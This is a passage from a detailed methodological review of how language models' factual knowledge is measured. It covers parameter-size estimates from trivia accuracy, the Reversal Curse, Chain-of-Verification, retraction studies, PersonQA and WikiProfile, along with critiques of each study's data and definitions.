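The line predicts 38% for a model with 7 billion parameters, 54% for one with 70 billion and 69% for one with 700 billion. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy among these models (R² = 0.910). Li left out some models that refused too often or that later training had damaged. The R² is 0.815 for the 100 open models in his analysis of release dates, so the close fit depends partly on which models are in the sample.

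Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each word. Across the 41 such models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used for each word (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). One would expect this if the facts are spread over all the experts.

Li then used the formula in reverse to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% prediction interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The interval is wide because a difference of only eight points in accuracy corresponds to a factor of 3.2 in parameters, and a change in how often a model guesses can easily shift accuracy by that much. Estimates for the largest models are even less certain because the formula was fitted to only two sizes of open model above a trillion parameters.

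The method relies on the theory that models need parameters to store facts. Specifying a founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, and published estimates put a model's capacity at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Knowing more facts therefore requires more parameters, however clever the training. The argument is sound, but it does little to determine the estimates of model size, because the answers to all 1,400 questions, at 9 bits each, would fit into fewer than 10,000 parameters. Those estimates come from the fitted line and depend on the assumption that a closed model has about as many parameters as an open model with the same score. The assumption would fail if a developer trained a smaller model for longer on obscure text.

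### How much of the size trend is built in

Li's selection of questions raises a more basic problem. He put every candidate question to six "landmark" models, ordered from weakest to strongest. A question's tier is the position of the weakest landmark that answered it correctly, and questions that none of the six answered correctly went into the seventh tier. Li dropped any question that a landmark missed but a weaker one answered correctly, which removed about 15% of the candidates.

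He dropped these questions because he thought they were probably ambiguous. Some must be, but others may be good questions about facts that the smaller model happened to retain and the larger one did not. Dropping them removes evidence against the claim that larger models know more.

The procedure also largely determines the landmarks' scores. Each landmark must correctly answer every question in its own tier and the easier tiers, and miss every question in the harder tiers, so the weakest should score one seventh, the next two sevenths, and so on. The reported scores are close to these values.

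| Landmark | Parameters | Score implied by the selection | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 14% | 17.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 29% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | 43% | 46.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | 57% | 54.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 71% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed | 86% | 85.6% |

From the smallest to the largest of the five landmarks of known size, the implied score rises by 57 points while the number of parameters grows about 2,000-fold. That is 17 points for each tenfold increase, close to the fitted line's slope of 15.9. The slope therefore comes mostly from the design, and a different choice of landmarks would have changed it. Most of the other models fall near the line, which the choice of landmarks did not guarantee.

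Li acknowledges the circularity and defends the result by estimating each model's size from its accuracy, using a line fitted to the other 92 models. The R² hardly changed, at 0.907. This check shows that the fit doesn't depend on any single landmark's place on the graph, but the landmarks were still used to choose the questions. A better test would be to build a new question set with different landmarks, or to keep the dropped questions and measure how much the fit worsens.

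Li found more reassuring evidence outside the dataset, in developers' published scores on SimpleQA, whose questions were chosen without his landmarks. Across ten open models, size accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The sample is small, but this result, together with those of PopQA and Head-to-Tail, makes it unlikely that the size trend is merely an artefact.

The size estimates are far more fragile. In *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis from the original paper's first version, which subtracted a point for each wrong answer. The paper stated that negative tier scores were not raised to zero, but the code did raise them, which inflated the scores of small models that guess a lot. When Sturb and LawrenceC removed this floor and 131 questions they considered ambiguous or wrong, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion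 parameters to about 1.5 trillion. They do not trust the lower figure either, and take the change as a sign that the method is too sensitive to such choices.

In a reply, Li wrote that he had produced the paper, code and dataset with AI agents in about four days, without any review, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revision reports ranges and drops the penalty, which makes the floor irrelevant. It still shows signs of haste, since its text says that the method estimates Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters, while its own results give 86 billion.

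### Knowledge that refusals hide

Refusals score zero, so a model that declines to answer can score as low as one that doesn't know the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an average accuracy of 72.6%, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, only 51.1%. By the formula above, Sonnet 4 would have less than a twentieth of the parameters of 3.7 Sonnet, but a more likely explanation for its lower score is that it declines more questions. In the fifth tier, 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of the questions and answered 77% correctly. Sonnet 4 declined 85% and answered 15% correctly, so it gave almost no wrong answers.

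The comparison does not prove that Sonnet 4's parameters contained the answers it withheld, since it is a different model and may have retained less. Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is more informative. Claude Opus 4.1 averages 56.1% when it answers immediately and 70.7% when it reasons first. In the fifth tier, the figures are 25% and 71%. Reasoning can produce some lucky guesses, but it is hard to see how it would produce hundreds of obscure names and dates that the parameters did not contain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 11 points lower when it reasons, which Li attributes largely to increased caution. Across 30 such pairs, reasoning added 2.3 points on average.

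Penalising wrong answers changes how models compare on factual knowledge. GPT-4.1 almost never declines to answer, and in the three hardest tiers its hallucination rate, as AA-Omniscience defines it, is about 98%, compared with an average of 11% for Claude models. Li's method estimates GPT-4.1 at 2.2 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.54 trillion without a penalty, but both at 1.2 trillion when each wrong answer loses one point. With or without the penalty, the score depends on both a model's stored knowledge and how readily it guesses.

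### Does the obscure end need vastly larger models?

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training text. Later models have done much better than that estimate suggests. GPT-5.5 answers 95% of the fifth-tier questions, all of which a model with 235 billion parameters failed.

The shape of the curve may be part of the explanation. Accuracy on facts of a given obscurity stays low until models reach a certain size, then climbs steeply and levels off near the top. A straight line drawn through the flat early part therefore greatly overestimates the size needed for high accuracy. On Li's sixth tier, for example, accuracy among open models rises by only 7.7 points for each tenfold increase in size. DeepSeek-V3 scores 23% and GPT-5.5 scores 67%, so on that line GPT-5.5 would need about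 500,000 times as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3, or more than 10¹⁷ in total. It almost certainly has far fewer.

The comparison with 2023 is loose, however. Li has no document counts, so his fifth-tier facts may have more support in training text than the ones Kandpal and colleagues had in mind. Newer models also learn from different and usually larger collections of text, where a once-rare fact may appear many times. The sixth tier consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly, and this selection probably favours other recent models from large companies.

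Storage space may not be the main limit on how many facts a model learns. Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model with about a trillion parameters could memorise every fact in Wikidata if it were trained on each one 100 times. Ordinary training text repeats most of those facts far less often, so a model can have room for an obscure fact and still fail to learn it. This fits the result of removing documents.

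If accuracy depends on repetition and size, newer models should be only slightly more accurate than older ones of the same size. Li tested this on the 100 open models, which came out between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), which is not statistically significant. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions on which reasoning helps, the gain at a given size was about 2 points a month. Sturb and LawrenceC checked the first version's time result in several ways, including controlling for developer and model family, and still found it.

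The finding rules out rapid improvement but not slow improvement. The top of the interval is about 4 points a year, enough for a model to match one nearly twice its size from the year before. Excluding the six smallest models raises the estimate to 0.2 points a month, which is close to significant (*p* = 0.06). Li does not control for how often models decline to answer. If newer open models decline more often, the scores would not reflect some of their additional knowledge.

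### Faults in Wikidata's obscure entries

Questions about obscure facts are hard to check because the reference answer may come from an entry that few people have read. After a first round of testing, Li audited the Wikidata questions against Wikipedia and other sources. The scope of the audit is unclear, because he says it covered 557 questions, all in the three hardest tiers, but his breakdown lists 341 Wikidata questions in those tiers and 557 in the whole set.

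Some entries were wrong. Wikidata dated Makran Medical College to 2015, while Wikipedia gives 2017. It also listed Susse Frères, the foundry that cast the sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I* in bronze, as its creator instead of the sculptor, Alberto Giacometti. Other entries were right but led to questions that nobody could answer with confidence, such as the year in which "Putnam" was founded. The entry was for the town in Connecticut, but there is also a Putnam County in Florida. The audit led to 119 changes. Li corrected 4 answers, added details such as a country to 64 questions, and replaced 51 questions.

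Reliability varied greatly with the relation. In about 120 checks of obscure entries, the share that held up was:

| Relation | Entries that passed |
|---|---|
| Body of water a river flows into | 100% |
| Founding year | about 95% |
| Country of a cape, island, lake or mountain | 75–100% |
| Director of a film | 67–100% |
| Sculptor | about 70% |
| Screenwriter | 50% |
| Location of headquarters | 25% |

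The percentages for individual relations are rough because each is based on so few checks. They still matter for PopQA, which uses several of these relations. For the film *Lady Snowblood*, Wikidata listed the illustrator of the original manga, Kazuo Kamimura, as the screenwriter instead of Norio Osada. If such errors are more common for little-known films, some of the apparent ignorance of obscure facts is due to errors in Wikidata.

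A tier for questions that every model misses will also collect questions with wrong reference answers. The questions Li corrected had been in the seventh tier, for questions that no landmark model could answer. They moved to the fifth tier once he fixed their reference answers, because model answers he had marked wrong were right.

The audit missed some faulty questions. Sturb and LawrenceC found that 86 of the 345 computer scientists shared a name with another notable researcher. Li then ran a stricter automated check, removed 89 questions from the scoring, and found that the estimates for leading models changed by less than 5%. Faulty questions thus have little effect on comparisons between models, because every model is given the same questions, but they have more effect on absolute accuracy in the hardest tiers, where few answers are correct.

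### Page views, document counts and citations

Li also compared several proxies for popularity with the share of models that answered each question correctly. A researcher's citation count is the number of times other academic works refer to their publications.

| Proxy | Relation to accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | correlation of 0.77 (78 questions) | the same for every fact about an entity |
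| Number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on the entity | correlation of 0.50 (557 questions) | counts languages, not readers or documents |
| Citations | rank correlation of 0.58 (345 researchers) | often mixes up people with the same name |
| Training documents that mention both entities | accuracy rises with the count and falls when documents are removed | requires the training text |

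The first three figures come from different questions, so they can't be strictly ranked. Li, however, compared page views and language editions on the same 78 questions, and the number of language editions added nothing after accounting for page views. For models whose training text is secret, page views are the best readily available proxy, though 78 questions are weak evidence.

Citation count works more like an upper limit on how many models recognize a researcher. No researcher with fewer than 50 citations was recognized by more than 15% of the models, but many with over 10,000 were recognized by fewer than half. Every model recognized Tri Dao, who had about 3,000 citations in the database, probably because his software FlashAttention appears in many tutorials and code libraries. Some of the apparent exceptions were errors in the data. One little-known computer scientist had 46,000 citations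 on record, but they belonged to a namesake in another field.

Document counts come closest to measuring what a model learns from and, unlike page views, can differ between two facts about the same entity. Thousands of texts name a famous bridge, but few say when it opened. For the most prominent entities in Li's Wikidata questions, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right year only 47% of the time. For the most obscure entities, the figures were 30% and 26%.

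## Questions about celebrities, their parents and their birthplaces

A direct question names a film star and asks for the star's mother, while a reverse question names the mother and asks for her child. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that GPT-4 often answered the direct question but not the reverse one, although both rest on the same triple and have the same count of training documents that mention both people. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name Cruise as her son.

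### Collecting the celebrity pairs

Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular people on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It named 79% of them, which gave 1,573 pairs of child and parent. The researchers then asked GPT-4 for a child of each of these parents, and it named the celebrity for 33% of them. (The caption of one chart puts this at 28%.)

The 79% and the 33% have different denominators. The first is a share of all the parents, while the second is a share of only the pairs that GPT-4 had supplied, so its accuracy at naming the parent from the celebrity is 100% on those pairs by construction. GPT-4 failed to name the celebrity from the parent for two-thirds of them. Choosing the pairs this way exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it leaves out any fact that GPT-4 could produce only in reverse. It also treats GPT-4's answers as correct, so if GPT-4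 invented a parent, the reverse question would have no right answer.

The prompt described the model as a terse assistant that knows about many people, and told it to reply "I don't know" if the answer was unknown or did not apply. Three solved examples followed, about a child of Barack Obama, Elon Musk's mother and Kathy Pratt's mother. Only the last was answered "I don't know". Kathy Pratt is little known, and most reverse questions also start from a little-known person, so this example may have made GPT-4 more likely to decline them. The reported accuracy does not separate refusals from wrong names, so the experiment does not show how often GPT-4 hallucinated a child.

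A parent may have several children, so a true answer could name the celebrity's brother or sister. Berglund and colleagues therefore asked each question ten times, with some randomness in the responses, and counted it as correct if at least one response named the celebrity. Under this rule, a model that produces the right name only once in ten tries on average has a 65% chance of passing. A model that names the same sibling every time fails, even though all ten answers are true. The 33% is best read as a rough estimate of how often GPT-4 could produce the celebrity's name at all. The rate would have been lower if each question had been asked only once.

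OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, which would lower its score on questions about parents. Berglund and colleagues therefore tested the original Llama models, which had no such training, and found that all of them were much better at naming the parent than the child. GPT-3.5 showed the same gap. None of these models had supplied the parent-child pairs, but GPT-4 had, and its selection may still have favoured pairs in which the parent is easy to name when given the child.

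### Fame or word order

Reversing one of these questions also changes its subject from a famous person to an obscure one. GPT-4's failures could therefore be another case of the pattern in PopQA, where accuracy is lower for subjects with few page views. Many models learn internal features that mark a name as known, and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" may not activate them. However, the answer to the reverse question is a famous name, which should make it easier to guess.

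Berglund and colleagues favour an explanation based on word order. If the training text repeatedly states that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, a model trained to predict the next word practises producing her name after his, but not his after hers. They call the resulting failure the Reversal Curse.

To test this without any influence from fame, the researchers invented people such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about them. In one group of 30 facts the name always came before the description, and in another the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. After training with the description first, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. After training with the name first, it gave the right description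 for a name 50.0% of the time, but the right name for a description 0% of the time. In that second test, the right name was no more probable than a random one from the set.

When the prompt contained the fact, accuracy was close to 100% in both directions, even for the smallest model. The failure to reverse statements is therefore specific to facts that a model must retrieve from its parameters.

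Tests with invented people are clean but artificial. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) returned to the real celebrities in *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training* and controlled the order in which the names appeared in the training text. They trained four copies of LLaMA-7B on 1,513 of the pairs, using a different sentence pattern for each copy, and then asked each copy about both people in every pair.

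| Sentence pattern in training | Accuracy when asked for the celebrity's parent | Accuracy when asked for the parent's child |
|---|---|---|
| "[Celebrity]'s mother is [parent]" | 99.7% | 6.2% |
| "[Celebrity] is [parent]'s child" | 79.4% | 1.4% |
| "[Parent] is [celebrity]'s mother" | 6.5% | 98.6% |
| "[Parent]'s child is [celebrity]" | 1.3% | 99.3% |

When the parent's name came first in training, the usual pattern reversed. The model could almost always name the famous child of an obscure parent but could hardly ever name the parent of a famous child. Fame cannot explain the reversal, because the names are the same in all four rows. The relation word mattered little, except that "child" does not reveal whether the parent is a mother or a father, which probably accounts for the 79.4%. Worked examples of how to reverse a statement barely helped, and accuracy at naming the parent's child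 in the first row stayed at about 6%.

The near-perfect scores come from 30 passes over a small set of sentences and would not carry over to ordinary training. But the experiment shows that word order alone can produce a gap as large as GPT-4's. It doesn't show how much of GPT-4's gap came from word order, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what its training text contained.

In ordinary text, fame and word order are connected. People write about Tom Cruise and mention his mother, but few write about her and then mention him. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, attribute the persistence of the reversal curse to Zipf's law, the tendency for a few items to be very common and most to be rare. Common facts eventually appear in both orders, but a rare fact may appear in only one, even in trillions of words. They trained models on each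 text twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed but the names kept intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

The pairs also show how a model can encode a fact but fail to recall it. GPT-4's answer to the direct question shows that it has stored the link between Cruise and his mother. A test with only the reverse question would miss this. The later dataset WikiProfile adds multiple-choice questions to check whether a model can recognise an answer that it fails to produce.

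### Politicians who were not born in New York

Language models can also make mistakes about famous people, even when they can state the relevant facts. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for politicians born in New York City. Its list wrongly included Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg, although it correctly answered Chicago and Boston when asked separately where each was born.

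Clinton represented New York in the Senate and Bloomberg was the city's mayor, so their names often appear near the city's. A model that chooses names by association with the city would list both. Word order may also contribute to the error, since biographies usually give the person first and the birthplace second, while the question starts from the place. Dhuliawala and colleagues did not test these explanations.

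Llama 65B was tested on 56 questions, generated from Wikidata, that ask for people in a given profession who were born in a given city. Each question has about 600 accepted answers, so a model does not need to know any particular person. Llama 65B gave an average of 0.59 correct names and 2.95 wrong ones per question, so only about 17% of its names were correct. When it checked those names one at a time, it answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly.

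The comparison uses only about 200 names. The two tasks also differ slightly, because a listed name must satisfy two conditions, while the answer to a checking question needs only one correct fact. And a politician counts as an error if Wikidata lacks either the person or their birthplace. But these problems are unlikely to explain a gap between 17% and 70%.

Chain-of-Verification uses this gap by having the model draft a list, write questions to check it, answer them and then revise the list. In the version that worked best on these questions, the model answers the checking questions without seeing its draft, because it tends to repeat errors it can see. The share of correct names rose from 17% to 36%. Wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per question, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. The average list shrank from three or four names to about one, so much of the improvement came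 from listing fewer names.

The wording of a check also matters, because a model tends to agree with a proposed answer, which makes a question that contains one a poor test of what the model knows. When asked where John F. Kennedy Jr. was born, ChatGPT correctly answered Washington, D.C. When asked whether he was born in Boston, it said yes, then said in the same response that he was born in a Washington hospital. On a related set of list questions, 22% of the names in Llama 65B's final answers were correct when it checked them with open questions, compared with 19% when it used yes/no questions.

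### Rebuilding both datasets

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, used both kinds of question to study retraction, which they define as a model acknowledging an error in its answer immediately and without a prompt to check it. They first had to rebuild the datasets, because Dhuliawala and colleagues had not released their questions and because the ten-try rule for the celebrity pairs could not establish whether any single answer was correct.

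Yang and Jia's version of the list questions, WIKIDATA, pairs popular professions with popular cities. Each question asks for one name, such as a writer born in Oran, Algeria. They kept a combination only if Wikidata held at least one correct answer. CELEBRITY contains the reverse questions about parents, such as "Name a child of Joe Jackson". For each parent, Yang and Jia collected all the children and accepted any of them, so Janet Jackson is a correct answer. The earlier rule accepted only the particular celebrity on the list.

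They then built separate tests for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Olmo 2 7B. They sampled each model's answers and asked it checking questions about each person it named, such as the person's birthplace and profession. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's responses to the checks conflicted with the original question. For example, if a model named Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York, they kept that answer only if the model gave a different birthplace for her when asked separately. They also included correct answers for which the model answered every check correctly.

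In the test, the model receives the question and the chosen name as the start of its own response, then continues writing. It might stop after the name, or add that Clinton was in fact born in Chicago. A larger Llama model judged whether the continuation withdrew the answer, and agreed with human readers on 77 of 80 examples. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each model withdrew, as reported by Yang and Jia, and the share of correct answers that it withdrew, calculated from their other figures.

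| Model | WIKIDATA: wrong answers withdrawn | WIKIDATA: correct answers withdrawn | CELEBRITY: wrong answers withdrawn | CELEBRITY: correct answers withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 2.8% | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.2% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13.2% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The models did not withdraw most of their wrong answers. On WIKIDATA, they did withdraw wrong answers far more often than correct ones, but on CELEBRITY, Olmo withdrew very few answers and did so at nearly the same rate whether they were wrong or correct.

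Yang and Jia take the checks as evidence that the model knows its answer is wrong. This is persuasive for Clinton but less so for obscure people. A wrong answer is kept if the model gives the person a birthplace that conflicts with the question, even if that birthplace is also wrong, and almost any guess would conflict. The model could therefore contradict some of the errors in these tests by luck, without any knowledge to base a retraction on. If this happens more often with children of obscure parents, it would help explain why the rates on CELEBRITY are lower.

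The rates also depend heavily on the prompt. On WIKIDATA, Llama 3.1 8B withdrew 26% of its wrong answers when told to name a person, 46% when the question began "Can you name", and 6% when the question ended with an instruction to name just one. Part of the reason is that a model can't correct a name if it stops right after giving it, as Llama did in 74% of cases. When Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the name to force Llama to continue, it withdrew 57% of its wrong answers. Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen almost never stopped right after the name on WIKIDATA and still withdrew only 11% of its wrong answers.

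To find out why models stand by such answers, Yang and Jia trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate correct from incorrect answers to general trivia questions. They call its output the model's "belief" in its answer. On the new tests, the probe was not very good at detecting correct answers, but it was much better at predicting which answers the model would withdraw. Yang and Jia then changed the activations at the last piece of the name. Pushing them towards the pattern for incorrect answers made Llama withdraw 93% of its wrong answers on WIKIDATA, and pushing them the other way reduced this to under 1%, so the activations influence retraction as well as predict it. However, the first change did not give Llama the missing knowledge, since it also made the model withdraw about 87% of its correct answers.

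Training can make retraction more selective than this. After Yang and Jia trained Llama on similar examples labelled as correct or incorrect, it withdrew 85% of the wrong answers and about 24% of the correct ones. That is a large improvement for someone who mainly wants to avoid false names, but losing a quarter of the correct answers is a serious drawback if wrong ones do little harm.

The low withdrawal rates may not hold for larger or newer systems. On its own version of WIKIDATA, Llama 3.1 70B withdrew 53% of its wrong answers, about twice the share of the 8B model. Yang and Jia excluded reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and often correct themselves before answering. The two datasets also can't show how often models make errors in ordinary use, because Yang and Jia chose questions that provoke errors and then selected errors that the model had contradicted elsewhere.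 The percentages measure only how often a model withdraws such errors.

### PersonQA

PersonQA is OpenAI's own test of facts about people. OpenAI has not published the questions and describes the set only as questions and publicly available facts about people. The system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, a document on safety tests released with them in April 2025, reports results for both models and for o1, an earlier reasoning model (OpenAI, 2025).

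The system card gives an accuracy and a "hallucination rate", which OpenAI loosely describes as how often the model hallucinated. A later system card defines it as whether the model answered incorrectly. If that definition also applies here, the hallucination rate is the wrong share, the remaining responses were refusals, and the other rows of the table can be calculated from the two reported figures.

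| PersonQA measure | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Wrong share | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Neither correct nor wrong | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Attempted accuracy | 75% | 64% | 43% |
| Hallucination rate (AA-Omniscience definition) | 30% | 80% | 75% |
| Net score | 31 | 26 | −12 |

The newer o3 gave twice the share of wrong answers that o1 did, but also more correct ones. OpenAI attributes this to o3 making more claims overall, and adds that the cause needs more research. Out of every hundred questions, o3 did attempt 29 more than o1, with 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. If the additional answers came from questions that o1 had declined, o3 was right on only about four in ten of them. A user would be better off with o3 only if the harm from a wrong answer were less than about 0.7 times the benefit of a correct one.

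The poor result for o4-mini has a different explanation. OpenAI expected it because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. The figures fit this explanation, since o4-mini was correct less often than o1 despite attempting many more questions.

OpenAI describes the difference between o1 and o3 on SimpleQA as minor: o1 answered 47% of the questions correctly and 44% incorrectly, while o3 answered 49% correctly and 51% incorrectly. The difference may be small partly because o1 declined only about 9% of the questions, so a less cautious model had few additional questions to get wrong. On PersonQA, o1 declined more than a third. The gap between two models' rates of wrong answers can therefore vary widely between datasets, depending on how many questions the more cautious model declines.

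Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that as far as he could tell OpenAI had shared no other details of PersonQA. He found the rise from 16% to 33% interesting but doubted that it justified dozens of headlines about models that hallucinate more. Without the questions, nobody outside OpenAI can check the reference answers or the grading. They also cannot tell whether the people are celebrities or minor officials, so they cannot separate the effect of popularity from that of o3's greater readiness to answer.

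OpenAI kept using PersonQA for at least one later product, *ChatGPT agent*, whose system card reports results on both PersonQA and SimpleQA. Because the agent can always browse the web, OpenAI compared it with a version of o3 that could browse too, which did better than o3 had in April. With browsing, the test was no longer closed-book, so its results reflect searching as well as stored knowledge. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, gives results for SimpleQA alone and refers readers to the main GPT-5 card for newer hallucination tests.

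## WikiProfile: facts that are stored but not recalled

GPT-4 failed to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, Tom Cruise, because it could not recall a fact it had stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) measures how often wrong answers have this cause. In the title, "empty shelves" are facts that a model never stored, and "lost keys" are facts that it stored but cannot recall. The paper's dataset, WikiProfile, has ten questions on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers, most of them at Google, tested 13 Google and OpenAI models with and without thinking (writing out intermediate text before the answer). They collected eight responses to each question from each model in each setting, about 4.5 million in total.

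### Ten questions about one fact

One example fact in the paper is that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. The article mentions the band first and the club later, so a direct question asks for the club and a reverse question asks for the band.

| Task | What the model sees | Answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text completion | The start of the article, up to "Oasis played their first gig on 14 August 1991 at" | the Boardwalk club | encoding |
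| Question in context | The same text, with a direct question in place of the unfinished sentence | the Boardwalk club | encoding |
| Two direct questions | "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and a rewording | the Boardwalk club | knowledge |
| Two reverse questions | "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" and a rewording | Oasis | knowledge |
| Four multiple-choice questions | Each direct and reverse question with the answer and three wrong options | a letter | recognition |

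Text completion resembles what a model does in training. WikiProfile also includes the question in context because a model trained for conversation may continue the article sensibly without stating the fact.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 articles. It looked for names, dates and other details that the preceding text identifies uniquely but doesn't reveal. For example, it was instructed to reject "South Africa" as the end of a sentence about an airline based in Johannesburg, because a reader could fill that in without knowing anything about the airline. The model then answered each question using Google Search, and the researchers dropped the whole fact if any of its questions had more than one answer.

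Reverse questions were the hardest to get right. Many films may have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so a question whose answer is *There's Still Tomorrow* also has to name its director, Paola Cortellesi. About 2,200 of 5,000 candidate facts passed the automatic checks. The researchers then read the 237 facts on which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 of them.

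### Encoded, known and recalled

If a model gives *c* correct and *i* incorrect responses to a question, its grade for that question is

*g* = *c* / (*c* + *i*).

A model passes a test if *g* is above one half. It encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks without thinking, and it knows a fact if it passes all four direct and reverse questions. It recalls a fact if it both encodes and knows it. Calderon and colleagues deliberately made the test for knowledge stricter than the test for encoding. In their view, reproducing a fact once in a familiar context is enough to show that the model has stored it, but knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction.

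These definitions sort facts into five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each one.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemma 3 (1B) | Gemma 3 (27B) | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | no | 85.2 | 23.1 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | 13.0 | 31.6 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 10.9 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 0.5 | 8.6 | 10.3 | 21.5 | 14.9 |
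| Direct recall | yes | without thinking | 0.9 | 36.2 | 65.7 | 61.6 | 72.2 |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

For at most 0.5% of facts, models recalled the fact without thinking even though they had failed both encoding tasks. The researchers attribute this to noise.

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, GPT-5 encoded but failed to recall 34% of all the facts, and Gemini 3 Pro 26%. (The paper's introduction gives this range as 25–33%.) Thinking reduced these figures to 12% and 11%. GPT-5 had encoded three-quarters of the facts that it did not know even with thinking.

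The small models struggled to encode facts in the first place. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters encoded hardly any, so it had little to recall. The 27-billion-parameter version had far fewer encoding failures but more than twice as many recall failures, because it had stored many additional facts that it could not reliably produce.

### How much of the gap follows from the definitions

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, and as known if it passes all four of the others. Suppose that a model passes each of the six tasks for 90% of facts, and that the results are independent. It would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%, even though it was equally good at every task. In practice, a model that passes one question about Oasis will probably pass the next, so the definitions alone produce a smaller gap than this.

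GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it encoded, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for 65%. Its failure rate is therefore 35% by the paper's definition, but 17% if only direct questions count. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates are 26% and 13%. About half of each reported failure rate depends on requiring success in both directions. That requirement is reasonable for a study of how models store facts, but failing the reverse question doesn't affect a person who only wants to know where Oasis first played.

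Calderon and colleagues tested several other pass marks. When they required a grade above 0.99 on every task, GPT-5 still encoded about 91% of the facts and directly recalled 47%, compared with about 95% and 53% for Gemini 3 Pro. The gap between encoding and recall therefore does not depend on setting the pass mark at one half. But every test kept the rule of one success for encoding and four for knowledge, so the results do not resolve the objection to that rule.

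Wording appears to matter little. None of the 104 tests comparing success rates on the original and reworded questions showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. But these tests compare averages, so they could not detect a model that passed only the original wording for some facts and only the new wording for an equal number of others. Each of those facts would count as unknown.

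Faulty questions also make recall failures look more common than they are. If a reverse question is ambiguous, a model can complete the Wikipedia text correctly and still miss the question. The researchers found 3 errors in a sample of 50 facts that three of the four leading models had answered incorrectly, so this probably explains only a small part of the gap. Grading is a lesser concern, since a second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the original grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 responses.

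### Refusals drop out of the grade

The formula for *g* excludes refusals and partly correct answers. A model that answers correctly once and declines seven times therefore gets a grade of 1, the same as a model that answers correctly all eight times.

The effect on the averages is small because such responses make up less than 5% of the total. A stricter rule, which excludes a fact if any of its six encoding and knowledge questions has no gradable response, removed 6.8% of the facts for GPT-5 and 21% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, but GPT-5's rate of direct recall rose only from 61.6% to 61.8%. The researchers told models to respond only with the answer and did not offer them the option to decline, so WikiProfile provides a good deal of evidence about where wrong answers come from but almost none about whether a model would abstain if it could.

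### Whether completing the text proves storage

The encoding tasks give the model at least 30 words of the article, which may help it guess the answer. For example, the text about Oasis mentions Manchester, and the Boardwalk was a well-known Manchester club. Calderon and colleagues use this example to show how a model could infer the venue without having stored the fact, so they did not allow thinking in the encoding tasks. But a model may not need to write anything down to associate a new Manchester band with a Manchester club.

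The smallest Gemma model passed an encoding task for only 14% of the facts, so roughly 14% at most can be easy to guess from the context alone. A larger model has stored more information about Manchester and can presumably make better guesses from the same text. One could measure this guessing by giving models similar paragraphs about events after their training ended.

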